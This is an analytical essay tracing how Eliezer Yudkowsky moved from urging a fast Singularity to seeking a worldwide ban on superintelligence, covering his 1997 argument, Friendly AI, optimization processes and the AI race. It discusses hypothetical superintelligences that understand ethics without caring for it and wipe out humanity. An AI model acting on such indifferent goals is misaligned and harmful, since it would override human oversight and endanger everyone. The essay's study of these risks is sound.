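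Building superintelligence sooner makes humanity safer only if it reduces other dangers by more than it increases the danger from AI. Yudkowsky later came to see AI as by far the greater danger, and if he is right, the same comparison favours delay.

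## How Yudkowsky moved from hastening superintelligence to opposing it

At 17, Yudkowsky put up a web page called "Staring into the Singularity", which described producing something smarter than ourselves as our "sole responsibility". That November he announced the page to a mailing list in *Sites* (Yudkowsky, 1996), which offered readers an "Interim Meaning Of Life": "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" He had no fear of AI at the time and thought a sufficiently intelligent mind would be good without anyone designing it to be. Most of his later changes of position follow from giving up that belief.

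In *My Childhood Death Spiral* (2008), one of a series of blog posts about his own mistakes, Yudkowsky traces his early belief that a superintelligence would be moral to his childhood. His parents told him that experience and maturity mattered more than intelligence, and he decided that people who played intelligence down didn't understand it. When someone asked how he knew that a superintelligence would be moral, he thought they were playing down intelligence too. He believed that ethics depended on intelligence, because he had used his own to work out his ethics and nobody could explain the prisoner's dilemma, a puzzle about cooperation between selfish people, to a chimpanzee.

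The chimpanzee example shows only that moral reasoning takes some intelligence. More intelligence may not make anyone morally better, as clever criminals suggest.

### The argument of 1997

By 1997 he had a more careful argument, which he reconstructs from memory in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008). Set out as premises and a conclusion, it is roughly this:

1. Either some outcomes really are better than others, or none are.
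2. If none are, no choice is better than any other, so this possibility can't count for or against building a superintelligence.
3. If some are, people probably can't work out which, since philosophers have been arguing about it for 2,500 years. A superintelligence could.
4. A mind that works out what is right will do it.
5. So if anything is right, building a superintelligence is right.

Yudkowsky also responded to people who warned that a superintelligence would wipe out humanity. He argued that they must believe either that wiping out humanity was right or that nothing was right, in which case they had no grounds for objecting.

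The arithmetic behind the second premise is fine. Let p be the probability that something is right, and D the amount by which building a superintelligence would in that case be better than not building one. The expected gain is p × D + (1 − p) × 0, so as long as p is above zero, whether to build depends only on D.

The argument uses "right" in two senses. The fourth premise holds only if "right" means a conclusion that would move any mind that reached it, whatever the mind wanted beforehand. But people ordinarily use the word for things like kindness and fairness, which may not move every mind. The first premise therefore leaves out the possibility that some outcomes really are better, in the sense people care about, and that a superintelligence could understand this perfectly without being moved by it.

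Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that morality compels every mind, a 10% chance that nothing matters, and a 40% chance that morality matters to people but doesn't compel every mind. Yudkowsky's reasoning removes the 10%. That still leaves a four in nine chance that a superintelligence will have no reason to be good unless its builders give it one, and the danger of extinction comes from this possibility.

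Someone can know what is right without acting on it. A con artist, for example, understands kindness well enough to exploit it. An AI might similarly model human ethics in great detail to predict what people will do, without being motivated by those ethics itself. Some Kantian philosophers think that moral truths would motivate any fully rational agent. Even if they are right, an AI could be superb at engineering and planning without being rational in their demanding sense.

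In *Could Anything Be Right?* (2008), Yudkowsky adds a more practical difficulty. An AI needs some procedure for telling right from wrong. If its programmers can't write that procedure, perhaps the AI could write a better AI that finds it, but they would still have to write whatever leads to that discovery. Imagining more generations of AI didn't explain where the procedure would come from, and he had avoided thinking very hard about that question.

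### A movement built on the assumption

The same belief appears throughout *The Singularitarian Principles*, the code of conduct Yudkowsky (2000) wrote for Singularitarians. He asks them to treat anyone else's success as their own, and he says that a person who would count a rival's Singularity as a failure has no place in the community. This generosity makes sense if any superintelligence will turn out well, but if the result depends on the design, it matters a great deal who gets there first and how careful they are.

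Yudkowsky expected someone to create either a superweapon or a superintelligence sooner or later, and preferred the superintelligence because "at least intelligence can have conscience". He went further than most supporters would have, and thought that creating a superintelligence might still be a goal for everyone to share even if people somehow knew that any superintelligence would exterminate humanity, himself included. He thought dying to create something better was less pointless than dying of old age or in a war fought with nanotechnology.

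He based this deference on what he called the sovereignty of intelligence. Nearly everyone in the past, including Yudkowsky five years earlier, would have got the deepest questions wrong because they lacked arguments that people have found since. There are presumably more to find, so our present answers are probably wrong too. This is a good reason to be humble about our values, but it is a reason to trust a smarter mind only if that mind is trying to answer the same questions.

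*The Singularitarian Principles* also contains his early case against banning technologies. He opposed regulating even nanotechnology, which he feared. He thought rogue states or terrorists would develop whatever the democracies gave up, and a law against nanotechnology would soon be extended to AI. He also expected enthusiasts for rival technologies to waste their effort trying to ban each other's work. And he doubted that anyone knew the future well enough to choose which technologies to suppress, since AI hardware might turn out to need nanotechnology. He compared steering by suppression to steering a car "by shooting out the tires". None of these arguments depends on superintelligence being good, which may be why he kept repeating them after he began to doubt that it would be.

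Some of that doubt is already in the text. He writes that he was once sure that superintelligent meant "super-ethical" and that this would take the form of kindness and love. He still considers the first belief probably true but marks the second "unknown". But he revised the document in April 2001, so he may have added these hedges more than a year after the first version.

### Friendly AI and the place of the essay

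The change began in 2000 when, as Yudkowsky recalls in *That Tiny Note of Discord* (2008), he realized that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life was meaningless. Brian Atkins, who was paying for the institute, was probably one of them. Under the 1997 argument, this preference didn't count, because in a meaningless world nothing makes it right to respect what people want. But anyone who held it would have a motive to oppose his project and back another. Yudkowsky also disliked the idea of taking Atkins's money for something Atkins might regret. So he started to consider how programmers could write a fallback morality into an AI, in case it failed to find one for itself.

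Within about eight months of founding the institute, Yudkowsky was worried that high intelligence would not automatically bring benevolence. His work on Friendly AI began with this worry. That June, in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) separated the task of creating a human-level or smarter mind from the question of whether that mind would benefit the world. He set out the goals and architecture that he thought would make an AI benevolent, and examined how its psychology would differ from ours.

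In 2001 he did not yet think he had been wrong. In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* (2008), he describes Friendly AI at that time as a "contingency plan" he had added to the old strategy. He gave up his idea of an open-source project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, in which programmers would try every promising method at once. But he was otherwise in as much of a hurry as before, and wanted the institute to start programming as soon as it had enough money. Because he admitted the error a little at a time, he could repair his reasons for haste without ever asking whether he should still be hurrying.

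"Why Work Toward the Singularity?" belongs to this period. When it went online in October 2002, Yudkowsky had been writing about Friendly AI for well over a year, so he knew that a superintelligence might not be benevolent. Yet the essay only hints that things could go wrong. *Creating Friendly AI* states the condition that Kip could not find in the essay, which is that the new mind will help people if its builders design it to. An appeal to volunteers and donors could reasonably leave out the technical detail, but it could have included that condition. The omission is consistent with Yudkowsky still thinking of Friendly AI as a precaution against something unlikely.

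### The break with the old view

Yudkowsky gave up the old view soon after the essay appeared. He recalls in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008) that in late 2002 he looked back at his 1997 proposal for an AI. By then he understood what he calls an optimization process. He explains in *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008) that the idea came from a science fiction story he was trying to write, about a mindless physical effect that makes a particular outcome happen by constraining the events that lead up to it. When he compared the effect with human intelligence and natural selection, he noticed that each "squeezes the future into a narrow region of the possible".

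Natural selection has no intentions, yet it produced eyes and brains, so the power to shape the world doesn't depend on good intentions. Yudkowsky now pictured an AI as a model that links actions to outcomes and a utility function that scores those outcomes. With a different utility function, the same AI would pursue different outcomes. He concluded that his 1997 design, if it had worked, would definitely have wiped out humanity by turning everything within reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run.

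A commenter called Roko objected that not every mind works by maximizing a score, and that it would be dangerous to commit to building one that does. Yudkowsky agreed that people don't work this way, but stood by the insight. He was right to, because a mind can be powerful and indifferent to people without maximizing anything. Roko's point is stronger against the prediction of extinction, because a mind with limited or shifting aims might do great harm and still have no reason to use up everything people need to live.

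Yudkowsky says he isn't sure of the order of these events or even the year, and one commenter remembered the change happening about a year earlier. He had certainly changed his mind by the end of 2004, when he mentioned in a mailing-list message that he had been mistaken about the "inevitable benevolence" of superintelligences.

In 1997 he had also felt that, with so many lives at stake, he had to proceed with his best guess. He rejects this in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*: "You don't build a superintelligence based on an interim understanding." The daily death toll is a reason to want a safe design sooner, but it doesn't make an unsafe design work any better. Someone who accepts this can still weigh a year's deaths against a year's safety research, but can't use urgency as an excuse for not knowing whether the design is safe.

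### From building it to stopping it

For some years, Yudkowsky still meant to build a superintelligence once he knew how to make it safe. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) revised his account of what a Friendly AI should aim at, proposing that it do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. He still hoped that a smarter mind would find answers that people couldn't, but he now wanted it to start from what people care about instead of searching for a moral truth that would apply to every mind.

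The institute was slower to change its public description of itself. In April 2004, a month before the date Yudkowsky gives for the ideas in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, its website still listed creating the Singularity as its only purpose. By 2010, Yudkowsky and colleagues described its aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion.

In 2008, Shane Legg, a researcher who wanted to build AI, criticized Yudkowsky's new position in the comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. Legg argued that making an AI friendly would take longer than building the first powerful one, so a group that insisted on solving safety first would lose the race, and its work would probably not affect humanity's future. He also thought that anyone who worked on safety without a concrete design would miss important things.

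Yudkowsky answered that safety could not be a separate module, because the whole AI has to do the right thing. He said he had already found basic problems that looked fatal, and that other builders wanted to go ahead without understanding even those. He thought nobody could see what the problem required until they put their rivals and the "ticking clock" out of their minds. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, added that there is no point in getting somewhere faster unless you know the result will be good.

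Legg was right about who would lead the race, since companies, not Yudkowsky's institute, built today's most powerful systems. He was probably also right that researchers learn things from real systems that they wouldn't learn from theory alone. But neither point answers Nesov, because winning the race without knowing how to make the AI safe would be a disaster whichever group won.

Yudkowsky was slow to conclude that governments should stop the race to build superintelligence. In his 2016 *Scientific American* interview with Horgan, he wanted research that did not bring the end of the world closer, but doubted that laws could delay AI for long. In 2023, after ChatGPT had made AI a political subject, he called in *Time* magazine for an indefinite worldwide ban on training the largest systems, and said governments should be willing to enforce it with air strikes on data centres. Two years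 later he and Nate Soares, the institute's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone on Earth, and that countries should agree to prevent anyone from building one.

Their argument rests partly on how companies make AI. In 2001 Yudkowsky imagined programmers designing an AI's goals. Companies instead train a system by adjusting billions of numbers until it performs well, and nobody can read the system's goals from those numbers or set its goals precisely. On this view, the builders have less control over the result than he once expected to have.

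His demand for a ban is hard to reconcile with his earlier plan to evade AI regulation by moving to Australia or China. A ban covering every country avoids his old objection about rogue states, provided that the major powers enforce it. It does not remove his other objections. As late as 2008 he conceded that technology enthusiasts were more or less right about the bad effects of regulation, but he now thinks the alternative to a ban is much worse.

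*On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) presents evidence that Yudkowsky made dramatic and seemingly overconfident predictions at each stage of his career. Its author later thought that the post should have dropped its overall claim about how far to defer to him, or defended it more explicitly. This record is a reason to discount his present certainty, but it doesn't make his arguments weaker. People can see that intelligence doesn't guarantee goodness without trusting Yudkowsky. Concluding that extinction is nearly certain takes further premises, above all that nobody will learn to give AIs good goals in time, and his record matters most when judging those premises.

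### What he kept

Yudkowsky still holds many of the beliefs that made the essay hopeful. In *My Childhood Death Spiral* he says he still sees intelligence as "the lever that lifts worlds", and that when he thinks of the poor hands people are dealt, he thinks first of death and old age. His case for a halt still assumes that a good transhumanist future, in which people live far longer and become far more capable, is worth protecting from a badly built AI.

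Yudkowsky now opposes building superintelligent AI by present methods, but he still supports human intelligence enhancement, another of the institute's original routes to the Singularity. In December 2002 he wrote that he wanted organizations to pursue enhancement, and offered them his ideas if anyone would provide at least $100 million a year. He worked on AI instead at the time because nobody was paying for enhancement and computers kept improving. More recently he has recommended enhancement as a way to produce people who might be able to solve the AI safety problem.

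### DeepMind and OpenAI

Yudkowsky's warnings may also have helped to start the race he wants to stop. Around the time of the 2010 Singularity Summit, he introduced the investor Peter Thiel, an important donor to the institute, to Legg and Demis Hassabis, who were starting DeepMind. Thiel's fund became an early investor, and Google bought the company in 2014. OpenAI's founders started their own laboratory the following year, partly because they didn't want Google to control the technology. In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate artificial general intelligence. Altman said Yudkowsky had interested many people in it, helped DeepMind to get funding and influenced the decision to start OpenAI.

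Altman meant this partly as praise, and suggested that Yudkowsky might one day deserve a Nobel Peace Prize for it. On the favourable reading, somebody was going to build these systems anyway, and Yudkowsky's circle made sure that several of the people who did had already thought about the danger. Legg, for example, had argued with him about safety two years before starting DeepMind.

The less favourable reading is that he and the institute persuaded ambitious people to build superintelligence by describing it as the most important invention in history. Many of those people remembered its importance better than his conditions. In the 2008 discussion, Carl Shulman granted that it can make sense to cut some precautions to beat a more reckless rival, but warned that people go wrong when they apply this argument in a biased way. Each new company could make this mistake by assuming it was more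 careful than its rivals.

Altman's claim is probably too strong. Academic researchers and Google employees made several of the advances behind today's AI for their own reasons, and the technology also needed much better chips. Yudkowsky's circle more plausibly affected how soon investors funded companies that openly aimed at human-level AI, and how soon those companies began to compete. If so, the institute helped accelerate the arrival of the Singularity, as its old mission statement had promised, after Yudkowsky had stopped wanting to hasten it.
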